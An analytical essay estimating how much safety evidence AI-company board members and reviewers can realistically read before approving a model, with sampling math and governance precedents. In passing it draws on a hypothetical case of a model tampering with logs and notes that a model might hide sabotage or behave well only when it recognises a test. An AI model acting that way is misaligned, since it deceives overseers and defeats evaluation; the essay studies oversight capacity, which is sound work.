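A part-time director can probably read about 55 pages of technical safety material for one decision, with a plausible range of 30 to 110. Fifty-five pages is less than a third of Anthropic's 186-page risk report, or fewer than three of the 20-page transcripts in the hypothetical log-tampering case. A full-time reviewer could read about ten times as much, but would see less than 1% of the test records behind a frontier model.

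Nobody has measured how much AI approvers read, so these figures come from two formulas:

capacity in pages = reading hours × pages read per hour

coverage = capacity ÷ relevant pages

Coverage cannot exceed 100%. Most of the inputs come from boards of other organisations, so applying them to AI companies is an inference.

### Four hours before a meeting

Board Intelligence's *Finding the hidden cost* reports that directors spend three to four hours reading a board pack, however long it is. If so, lengthening the pack reduces the share of it they can read, but not the number of pages.

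Van Gaver thinks a well-prepared reader can manage at most 30 pages an hour, or 120 pages in four hours. The table also shows the number of pages at 15 pages an hour, a more realistic speed for unfamiliar technical text.

| Document | Pages | Coverage at 30 pages an hour | Coverage at 15 pages an hour | Hours to read it all (at 30 / at 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average board pack | 220 | 55% | 27% | 7.3 / 14.7 |
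| Average pack at a large company | 294 | 41% | 20% | 9.8 / 19.6 |
| Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | 186 | 65% | 32% | 6.2 / 12.4 |
| The same report and a 120-page system card | 306 | 39% | 20% | 10.2 / 20.4 |

The rows for AI documents are based on the director spending all four hours on one safety decision. If the director divided that time equally among the agenda items at an ordinary meeting, they could read only 11 pages per item at the faster speed.

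### A year of board work

A second method starts from the 242 hours a year that Spencer Stuart (2024) reports for directors of American public companies:

- 242 hours × 25% spent on safety = about 60 hours
- 60 hours × 50% spent reading = about 30 hours
- 30 hours × 30 pages an hour = about 900 pages a year
- 900 pages ÷ 8 decisions = a little over 110 pages for each decision

The two methods give 120 and about 113 pages, but this agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Both assume a reading speed of 30 pages an hour, so getting similar results doesn't show that the speed is correct. The reading times are also similar, but the 4 hours in one method cover every paper in the pack, while the 3.8 hours in the other cover only safety.

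Some of the yearly inputs are also generous. A quarter of board time is at the upper end of what most hospital boards spend on quality and safety together, and directors in NACD's 2015 survey spent 25% of their hours reading, rather than the half assumed here. Counting only the time they spent reading, in meetings and talking with managers, the share was still only 37%. If directors spent a quarter of their safety time reading, the result would fall to about 57 pages per decision, even at 30 pages an hour.

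The number of decisions, eight a year, is also a guess. It matches the average number of board meetings in the British research, but Anthropic released a model almost every month in 2026. With 12 decisions a year, an approver could read about 76 pages for each.

### Reading speed for safety evidence

Wake Forest University's *Estimation Details*, written to help lecturers judge their students' workload, estimates reading speeds by how difficult a text is and why someone is reading it. Converted to pages of 500 words, its estimates are:

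| Purpose | No new concepts | Some new concepts | Many new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the main ideas, skipping parts of the text | 60 pages an hour | 42 | 30 |
| Understand every sentence | 30 | 22 | 16 |
| Question and evaluate the text | 16 | 11 | 8 |

Thirty pages an hour is therefore a reasonable speed for a director who already knows the subject. A director new to machine learning would have to skim to keep up that speed. Rayner, Schotter and colleagues (2016) concluded in *So Much to Read, So Little Time* that there is no quick way to read faster without understanding less, though skimming can give a general idea of a text. A director who skimmed would probably miss a caveat in an appendix, such as the one about shorter tasks in the log-tampering case.

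The estimates below use low, middle and high reading speeds of 8, 15 and 30 pages an hour. The middle speed suits both a newcomer who wants to understand every sentence and a specialist who already knows the concepts and is looking for faults.

The speeds for critical reading are the least certain. Wake Forest University knows of no study that measured them, so it used the speed at which people memorise a text, and suspects that critical reading is even slower. Experts, however, may read faster than the middle speed. King, Christian and Volentine surveyed academics at five American universities in 2012 and found that they spent 32 minutes on each article they read. For an article of 8,000 words, that would be 250 words a minute, or 30 pages an hour. The academics probably skipped parts of many articles, so 30 pages an hour is closer to an upper limit than to a typical speed for close reading.

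Approvers also need time to reread and check. Pantelides says that taking notes, checking facts, comparing documents and studying charts all add to the time it takes to read a board pack. A director who reads 15 pages an hour and spends half an hour checking for every hour of reading gets through 10 new pages an hour. If checking takes as long as reading, the rate drops to 7.5 pages an hour, close to the low estimate.

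People may not absorb every page they read. Brysbaert describes an experiment in which people read difficult passages one sentence at a time and were occasionally asked whether their minds had wandered. They said yes for 42% of the sentences, and were less likely to answer questions about those sentences correctly. Approvers may concentrate better than volunteers reading test passages, but they will still absorb little from some of their 55 pages.

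### Estimates for four kinds of reader

The low column multiplies the fewest hours by 8 pages an hour, the middle column uses 15 pages an hour, and the high column multiplies the most hours by 30. Page counts are rounded to the nearest five.

| Reader | Low | Middle | High | Coverage of a 186-page risk report, middle case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time director | 20 pages (2.3 hours) | 55 pages (3.8 hours) | 150 pages (5 hours) | 30% |
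| Committee chair | 55 pages (6.7 hours) | 145 pages (9.7 hours) | 360 pages (12 hours) | 78% |
| Chief executive | 25 pages (3.2 hours) | 95 pages (6.3 hours) | 380 pages (12.6 hours) | 51% |
| Full-time reviewer | 160 pages (20 hours) | 600 pages (40 hours) | 2,400 pages (80 hours) | 100% |

The director's hours come from the yearly method, with totals of 148, 242 and 321 hours of board work. The committee chair's totals are 215, 310 and 385 hours. The estimate assumes that a chair whose committee oversees safety spends half of those hours on safety, since ten hours a month on the committee would come to 120 hours a year.

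This estimate may be too low for a chair under pressure. Some Australian risk committee chairs told ASIC that they needed five to 12 days a month. On the same assumptions, they would have 15 to 36 hours per decision, enough to read 225 to 540 pages at the middle speed.

The estimate assumes that a chief executive reads only in long blocks of time alone, which average about three hours a week in Porter and Nohria's *How CEOs Manage Time*, and spends all of them on this one decision for one, two or four weeks. The CEOs in that study spent between 10% and 48% of their working hours alone. If 18% of that time came in long blocks for each of them, as it did on average, they would have from about one hour to more than five hours a week.

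A full-time reviewer is someone whose main job is to read and test safety evidence, either as an approver or on an approver's behalf. There seems to be no survey of how many hours these reviewers spend reading, so the estimate assumes 20 hours a week for one, two or four weeks. The reviewer would spend the rest of each week rerunning analyses and questioning the people who ran the tests. They would need the evidence well before the board pack goes out because, according to ICAEW, directors of financial firms normally get their papers about a week before a meeting and sometimes only a weekend before.

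All four readers could cover much more of the risk report than of the primary evidence behind it. The director could read fewer than three of the 2,000 transcripts in the log-tampering case. The reviewer could read 30, almost exactly the number the AI classifier flagged, so reading the flagged ones would leave no time for the rest.

Real test records can be larger still. Even if each of Anthropic's 141,006 cybersecurity runs filled one page, the reviewer's 600 pages would be 0.4% of the total, and the high estimate of 2,400 pages would be less than 2%.

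### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at the director's middle values. The starting point is 57 pages, before rounding.

| Assumption | Values tried | Pages per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Share of board time spent on safety | 10% to 50% | 23 to 113 |
| Reading speed | 8 to 30 pages an hour | 30 to 113 |
| Number of decisions a year | 12 to 4 | 38 to 113 |
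| Hours of board work a year | 148 to 321 | 35 to 75 |
| Share of safety time spent reading | 25% to 50% | 28 to 57 |
| Checking time for each hour of reading | 1 hour to none | 28 to 57 |

The share of time spent on safety affects the result most, changing it by a factor of five. The range for that share is a judgement based on the hospital surveys. Reading speed has the next largest effect, a factor of almost four.

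A company can give safety a larger share of the agenda or ask its board to approve fewer things, but it can't do much about how fast directors read. Finding directors who can give 321 hours a year instead of 242 would add only about 18 pages per decision if the share of time spent on safety stayed the same.

Coverage depends far more on which pages count as relevant than on any of the assumptions in the table. A director who can read 57 pages could read the five-page summary in Anthropic's February report about 11 times, but only 0.04% of the cybersecurity records. No realistic increase in reading hours or speed would close that gap.

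The range of 30 to 110 pages warrants moderate confidence for a part-time director who makes about eight safety decisions a year. The middle figure of 55 is less certain because it depends on several assumptions that nobody has tested at an AI company. If two assumptions are wrong in the same direction, the true figure could fall outside the range. The conclusion that approvers can't read most of the primary evidence is much more certain, because it would hold even if the estimates were off by more than a factor of ten.

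### When a committee divides the reading

A committee can cover more pages by dividing them among its members, but fewer people then read each page. The relationship is simple:

different pages covered = members × capacity of each ÷ readers per page

For a committee of five part-time directors, each able to read 57 pages, the results are:

| Readers of each page | Different pages covered | Coverage of the 186-page risk report | Coverage of the report and a system card (306 pages) |
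|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 57 | 30% | 19% |
| Two | 142 | 76% | 46% |
| One | 284 | 100% | 93% |

If the committee members divided the pages so that only one of them read each page, they could finish the risk report and most of a system card. But if one member missed a problem, the others couldn't catch it because they wouldn't have read that page.

Some problems are also visible only to someone who reads two separate passages. In the log-tampering case, a reader had to connect the reported sevenfold fall with the appendix on shorter tasks. If the five directors divided the pages at random, with one reader per page, the chance that the same director read both passages would be 20%. With two readers per page, the chance that at least one director read both would be 70%. A committee would do better to give each member whole subjects, including the related appendices.

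If all five directors first read the same five-page summary and then divided the rest, they would still cover about 264 different pages. They would also need time to tell one another what they had found. At ten minutes each, this would take 50 minutes, as long as the shortest of the hospital quality committee meetings described earlier.

Committees can divide technical material by expertise, since specialists read it faster. But ICAEW warns financial firms that relying on a few experts weakens the board's collective responsibility, and that the extra work can deter experts from joining. Dividing the reading also risks repeating the failure in the Nimrod case, where organisations relied on checks that nobody had properly done. A list of who had read which pages would at least show the committee where the gaps in its reading were.

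Dividing the reading may not satisfy the law either. If a court treated a risk report like Centro's accounts, every member who formally approved the report would have to read all of it, and the committee could divide only the supporting material.

### Why AI companies might be different

Approvers at AI companies may know the subject much better than most directors. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee is a computer scientist, and many executives at AI companies have worked as researchers. In Wake Forest University's table, a reader who already knows the concepts reads nearly twice as fast as one who finds most of them new. That would raise the estimate for a director from about 55 pages to 110. But expertise in machine learning may not help much with a chapter on biological weapons, and an expert who looks hard for errors might read no faster than a newcomer.

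Executives may also follow the evidence as it comes in. An executive who has discussed test results every week and read earlier drafts needs to study only what has changed. Page counts would then understate what the executive knows, though much of that knowledge would come from conversations with the people whose work is under review. Directors are likely to get fewer of these updates. Porter and Nohria found that chief executives spent an average of 41 hours a quarter with their directors, but one spent six hours and another 165.

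People might also read more carefully when a mistake could cause a catastrophe. The evidence that senior people find more time for important matters is mixed. Nearly nine in ten of the chief executives in Porter and Nohria's study dealt with a crisis during its 13 weeks, but crises took up only 1% of their working time on average, or about eight hours. Those were mostly ordinary business crises, so they may be weak evidence of how someone would treat a dangerous AI model.

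A company could change the estimate most by setting aside time for a single decision. At 15 pages an hour, a director could read 240 pages in two eight-hour days, so they could finish the 186-page risk report and have more than three hours left for questions. It isn't clear that anyone could keep up that speed all day. Most of the studies Brysbaert reviewed lasted only a few minutes, and in the longest one people read for 80 minutes under each of five conditions.

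Two other differences would lower the estimate. A director can't easily clear two days for every decision when several come within about six weeks, as they did at OpenAI. Evidence that is still arriving also takes longer to read, because an approver has to reread pages that have changed. Transcripts full of code and tool output are unlike the prose in any of these reading studies, so the speeds used here could be much too high or much too low.

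## What could approvers reasonably be required to read?

A company could reasonably require a part-time director to read the 55 pages estimated earlier before each decision, made up of a short summary and about 45 pages of selected source documents. This is reasonable only if full-time reviewers read far more and report to the board directly. Reading a random sample large enough to find rare failures would take weeks, and reading everything could take more than a year.

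The table compares five possible requirements using the invented log-tampering case. The third column refers to the two facts missing from the executive summary: the motive the model gave in one transcript and the appendix's note about shorter tasks. The hours are estimates that assume the approver reads 15 pages an hour and, where the requirement includes questioning staff, spends an hour on that.

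| Requirement | Approver's hours | Would the approver learn the two facts? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 2,700 | Yes, if their attention held | Nobody has the time |
| Read a ten-page summary and question the named staff who vouch for it | 2 | Only if the staff mention them | The staff may not have checked either |
| Read the summary and 45 pages of source documents | 4 | Probably, with good rules for choosing the documents | Whoever chooses the documents controls what the approver sees |
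| Read 59 random transcripts | 79 | A 3% chance of seeing the motive, and no appendix | Rare failures escape |
| Read a ten-page memo from full-time reviewers and question them | 2, plus at least 40 for each reviewer | Probably | The reviewers may defer to the company |

### Reading everything

The best argument for reading primary evidence comes from a drug trial. In 2001, a journal article reported that the antidepressant paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial's original data and concluded that the drug was neither safe nor effective for them.

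The manufacturer had coded suicidal events as "emotional lability", which made them hard to recognise in the results. Le Noury and colleagues also found 50 adverse events in the patient files that were missing from the manufacturer's listings. Of the 23 in patients on paroxetine, 12 were psychiatric.

Even this team did not read all 275 patients' files. It read those of 93 patients who had left the trial early or become suicidal, and at least 1,000 pages were missing from them. The full set ran to about 77,000 pages, which would have taken about 5,100 hours to read at 15 pages an hour, or two and a half years of full-time work. The company's remote-access system was so awkward that effectively only one person could do the work.

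Some of the most important problems were visible without the patient files. The team's results on whether the drug worked matched the company's own full report of the trial. The only favourable results in the journal article came from four measures that were not in the trial's original plan, which anyone could have noticed by comparing the two. Two members of the team had worked on lawsuits over the drug, but the team published its data so that others could check the analysis.

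### Relying on named staff

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness*, issued in 2021 for bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets, allows boards to review summaries of policies and plans if these contain enough detail for an informed decision. Under the guidance, boards should also tell managers when the volume or structure of the papers they receive is a problem.

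An AI company could strengthen this arrangement by assigning each major claim in the summary to a named person, who would state which evidence they had read and what they were unsure about. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can raise concerns. Having many readers may help catch mistakes, but none of these employees is responsible for finding them.

A signature is worth little unless the signatory has to state what they read. The Nimrod case shows how sign-off can fail. According to Parallel Project Training, the ministry's project team put a relatively junior person in charge of managing the safety case without adequate supervision. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session "on a warm afternoon". The independent adviser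 signed without reading the reports, and The Independent quotes Haddon-Cave describing the adviser as "fundamentally lax and compliant".

An audit may not fix this. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to examine process rather than substance, and an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard the same complaint. Anthropic plans to have outsiders review, about once a year, whether it followed its policy's main procedures. Such a review could confirm that two executives received a risk report, but not that the report was right.

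### Adding selected source documents

A summary is more useful if the approver can check it against a few of the documents behind it. Pantelides recommends a similar structure for papers that go to several groups, with a front section that stands alone for the board and a detachable back section for a committee. In the log-tampering case, a director's 55 pages could consist of:

- the ten-page summary;
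- the 12-page technical report, including its appendix;
- one 20-page transcript, the most serious that anyone found;
- an eight-page memo from reviewers who disagree with the summary or doubt part of it;
- a five-page list of what the company did not test and which test methods it changed.

This selection would reveal both missing facts, but only because the classifier had flagged that run. Otherwise, nobody would have known to include the transcript. Whoever writes the summary also has a reason to choose a mild example, so someone else should pick the transcript. Directors could add a document they choose themselves, which would make it harder for the summary's writers to predict what the directors would read.

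Courts may expect directors to read everything they formally approve, so it would be safer to ask the board to approve a short document that refers to the longer ones. Lord Cullen, the judge in the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, thought a safety case could simply identify the methods used and where to find the details. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be succinct. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" because, in his experience, authors who set out to argue that something was safe tended to reach that conclusion.

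### What a random sample can find

Random sampling takes the choice of evidence away from everyone. Suppose a failure occurs in a share *p* of all transcripts. Each randomly chosen transcript then has a chance of 1 - *p* of being free of it, and the chance that *n* transcripts are all free of it is (1 - *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

1 - (1 - *p*)^*n*

For a 95% chance, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 - *p*). The table gives the results for five-page transcripts.

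| Share of transcripts with the failure | Transcripts needed | Hours at 30 pages an hour | Hours at 15 pages an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 | 20 |
| 1% | 299 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 500 | 1,000 |

A director who spent all 55 pages on random transcripts could read 11 of them. That would give a 43% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 5% of runs, and a 10% chance of seeing one that occurs in 1%.

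Random sampling is even less efficient for finding a single decisive transcript. In the log-tampering case, the model explained its motive in only one of the 2,000 runs. A random sample of 59 runs has a 3% chance of including that one, and a sample of 299 has a 15% chance. For a 95% chance, someone would have to read 1,900 transcripts.

The formula also assumes that the reader recognises every failure. If a reader notices only half of them, finding a failure that occurs in 1% of transcripts takes 598 transcripts instead of 299. Readers could notice a much smaller share if a capable model hides its sabotage well. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, none of the test transcripts will contain the failure, so reading all of them would not reveal it.

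A sample with no failures can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose a director read 59 random transcripts from the 1,969 that the classifier did not flag, and found no tampering. The director could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 1,969 contained tampering. But that would still allow as many as 98 missed cases, seven times the number the researchers confirmed.

Sampling finds problems with less reading when it concentrates on the riskiest material. In the original test, 11 of the 14 confirmed cases of tampering came from long tasks. If long tasks made up a fifth of the runs, 2.75% of those long runs involved tampering, and a sample of 108 of their transcripts would give a 95% chance of including at least one case. A sample from all the runs would need roughly 400 transcripts for the same chance.

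Random checks are also a good way to test whether a summary is fair. A reviewer could pick 29 factual claims from a risk report at random and trace each one to its source. If a tenth of the report's claims misdescribed their sources, the reviewer would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. At 15 minutes a claim, this would take a little over seven hours. Because the authors would not know beforehand which claims would be checked, they would have a reason to be careful with all of them.

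### Evidence from clinical trials

Medical researchers have tested whether checking a sample works as well as checking everything. In *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (2017), Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues randomly assigned 213 hospitals and other sites in 11 clinical trials to one of two kinds of monitoring. At some sites, monitors compared all the trial data with the original patient records. At the others, they checked every patient's consent but usually only 20% to 50% of patients' other key data, and checked more where they had noticed problems.

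Independent auditors then examined the records of 1,618 patients without knowing which kind of monitoring each site had received. The full checks took 2.7 times as many hours on site, but the auditors found no marked difference in major errors. Full checking might have reduced the frequency of errors by at most 8.2%.

This is the best evidence available for sampling, but it doesn't transfer easily to frontier AI. Brosteanu and colleagues excluded high-risk trials because their method required almost as much checking there as full monitoring. Deciding whether to approve a model that might help someone build a weapon seems closer to those trials. Auditors also found major errors for 62% of patients overall, so neither kind of monitoring prevented most problems. Many of these seemed to come from overly complicated trial rules, which checking could not fix.

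*Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) is more cautious. It reviews 28 articles on this kind of checking and rates the evidence that reduced checking matches full checking as only moderate. None of the articles measured the checkers' accuracy in absolute terms, so nobody knows how many serious errors they missed. An AI company could measure this for its own reviewers by planting known failures among the transcripts and counting how many they find.

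### Full-time reviewers who report to the approvers

Using full-time reviewers is the most promising way to get more of the primary evidence read. In the 40 hours assumed earlier, one reviewer could read all 14 transcripts with confirmed tampering and 16 others chosen at random. The reviewer could then spend another 40 hours rerunning analyses and questioning the people who ran the tests. The approver would need about two hours to read the reviewer's memo and discuss it.

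Banks have a similar arrangement. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, the chief risk officer's department should have unrestricted access to the board's risk committee, which oversees the department's budget and staffing. The board should also give the chief risk officer non-financial performance targets. Boards can hire outside advisers, and American stock-exchange rules require listed companies to pay for any the audit committee needs.

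There is little evidence on how well this arrangement works. The Federal Reserve based its guidance on practices its supervisors had observed, and gives no figures on whether banks that follow them get into less trouble. Silicon Valley Bank was large enough for the guidance to apply, but it had no chief risk officer for much of 2022. Its failure in March 2023 is therefore better evidence about ignoring the arrangement than about following it.

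An older precedent is the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose outside experts have examined the safety of American nuclear plants since the 1950s. They report directly to the commissioners who head the regulator, not to the staff who assess the plants. Serious reactor accidents are too rare to show whether the committee prevents them.

The main danger is that reviewers just add another summary and start to defer to the people they are checking. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers are a sensible starting point. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. Employees who own shares would fail the first rule, so an AI company with in-house reviewers would need other protections, such as letting only the board dismiss them and forbidding managers to edit their memos.

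Reviewers also need to know how people use the system in practice. According to Haddon-Cave, very few people at the Nimrod's home base knew that the aircraft had a safety case. He wanted front-line operators and maintenance staff to play a major part in writing future ones. At an AI company, this would mean talking to the staff who monitor models after release. They might have known about the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters.

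### Giving approvers more time

A company can also give approvers more time instead of shorter documents. The simplest way is to set a minimum reading period, but the usual standard of five working days is too short for a long report. A director who reads 15 pages an hour and spends slightly less than five hours a week on board work would need nearly three weeks to read Anthropic's August risk report, even with no other board work.

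Minimum periods also need enforcement. One company secretary told Pantelides the chair should announce that late papers will not go into the pack, and then follow through. For an AI model, the company should stop changing the evidence when the period begins, or at least give approvers a list of what has changed. Otherwise they may be reading an outdated version.

An AI company could send directors the test plan and the thresholds several weeks before the results. Another company secretary in Pantelides's report similarly suggested that a board due to approve something in December should begin discussing it in March. In the log-tampering case, a director who had read the test plan might have noticed that the retest used different tasks. Comparing the plan with what was reported also exposed the problem with the paroxetine article.

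Having the board make fewer decisions would help even more. The earlier estimate was that a director has about 30 hours a year to read about safety, enough for 450 pages at 15 pages an hour. With two decisions a year, a director could read 225 pages for each, enough for the whole August risk report. But executives would have to approve most models without the board. Anthropic partly deals with this by reviewing some past decisions about internal use in its next risk report, including whether they still look reasonable. Such a review can improve later decisions, but it can't undo a harmful release.

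The company could also pay directors for extra days when a decision is unusually important. Two days each from five directors would provide 80 hours for reading and questions. The fee should be the same whether or not they approve the model. Paying for extra days is probably the most practical option for the few releases that raise a new kind of risk, though directors with other jobs may not be free at short notice.

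### Does a duty help if nobody can fully meet it?

Supporters of a reading duty can argue that it improves behaviour even when approvers read only part of the evidence, because authors take more care if someone may check their work and approvers pay more attention if they have to sign. ASIC's report cites some support for this from the Financial Stability Board, an international body. When boards approved a statement of how much risk the company would take, directors understood it better than when boards only noted it. However, boards that choose to approve such statements may already be more interested in risk.

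The opposing argument is that people will sign whether or not they have read the material. Judges who authorise police searches have a task much like an approver's, because they decide from a written application by someone who wants approval. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, 2025) examined more than 33,000 applications in Utah's electronic system, which records when a judge opens and approves each one. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. Judges eventually approved 98% of applications.

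After accounting for length and complexity, de Figueiredo concluded that judges had apparently not read many of the approved applications carefully or in full. KSL NewsRadio's *Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026) reports that members of the state's judiciary have questioned his conclusions. Some applications are routine, and a high approval rate may partly reflect careful police work. But most warrants are far shorter than a risk report, so these judges could have met their duty to read them.

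An impossible duty is worse, because approvers can only refuse to sign or sign something untrue. A false statement that someone has read the evidence does more harm than no statement, since other people may then skip their own checks. It also lets authors excuse themselves by saying that the approver saw everything. Regulators have sometimes responded by asking less of boards. When the Federal Reserve reviewed 27 of its letters on what it expects of bank directors, it revised 12 and made nine inactive, according to Mayer Brown's *US FRB Finalizes Board Effectiveness Guidance* (2021).

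Each argument is right about a different duty. A duty to read 55 named pages could make authors and approvers more careful, because directors have time to meet it and the company can check whether they opened the documents. A duty to read 40,000 pages would mostly lead approvers to sign that they had read material they hadn't. The signed statement should therefore list what each approver read and name the people they relied on for the rest.

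A company could also ask approvers to give reasons. The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported a proposal to make Utah judges explain in writing why they approved a warrant. Someone approving an AI model could write half a page on which evidence mattered most and what result would have changed the decision. Such statements could easily become formulaic, especially if an AI system drafts them, so the reviewers should also question the approver about them in person.
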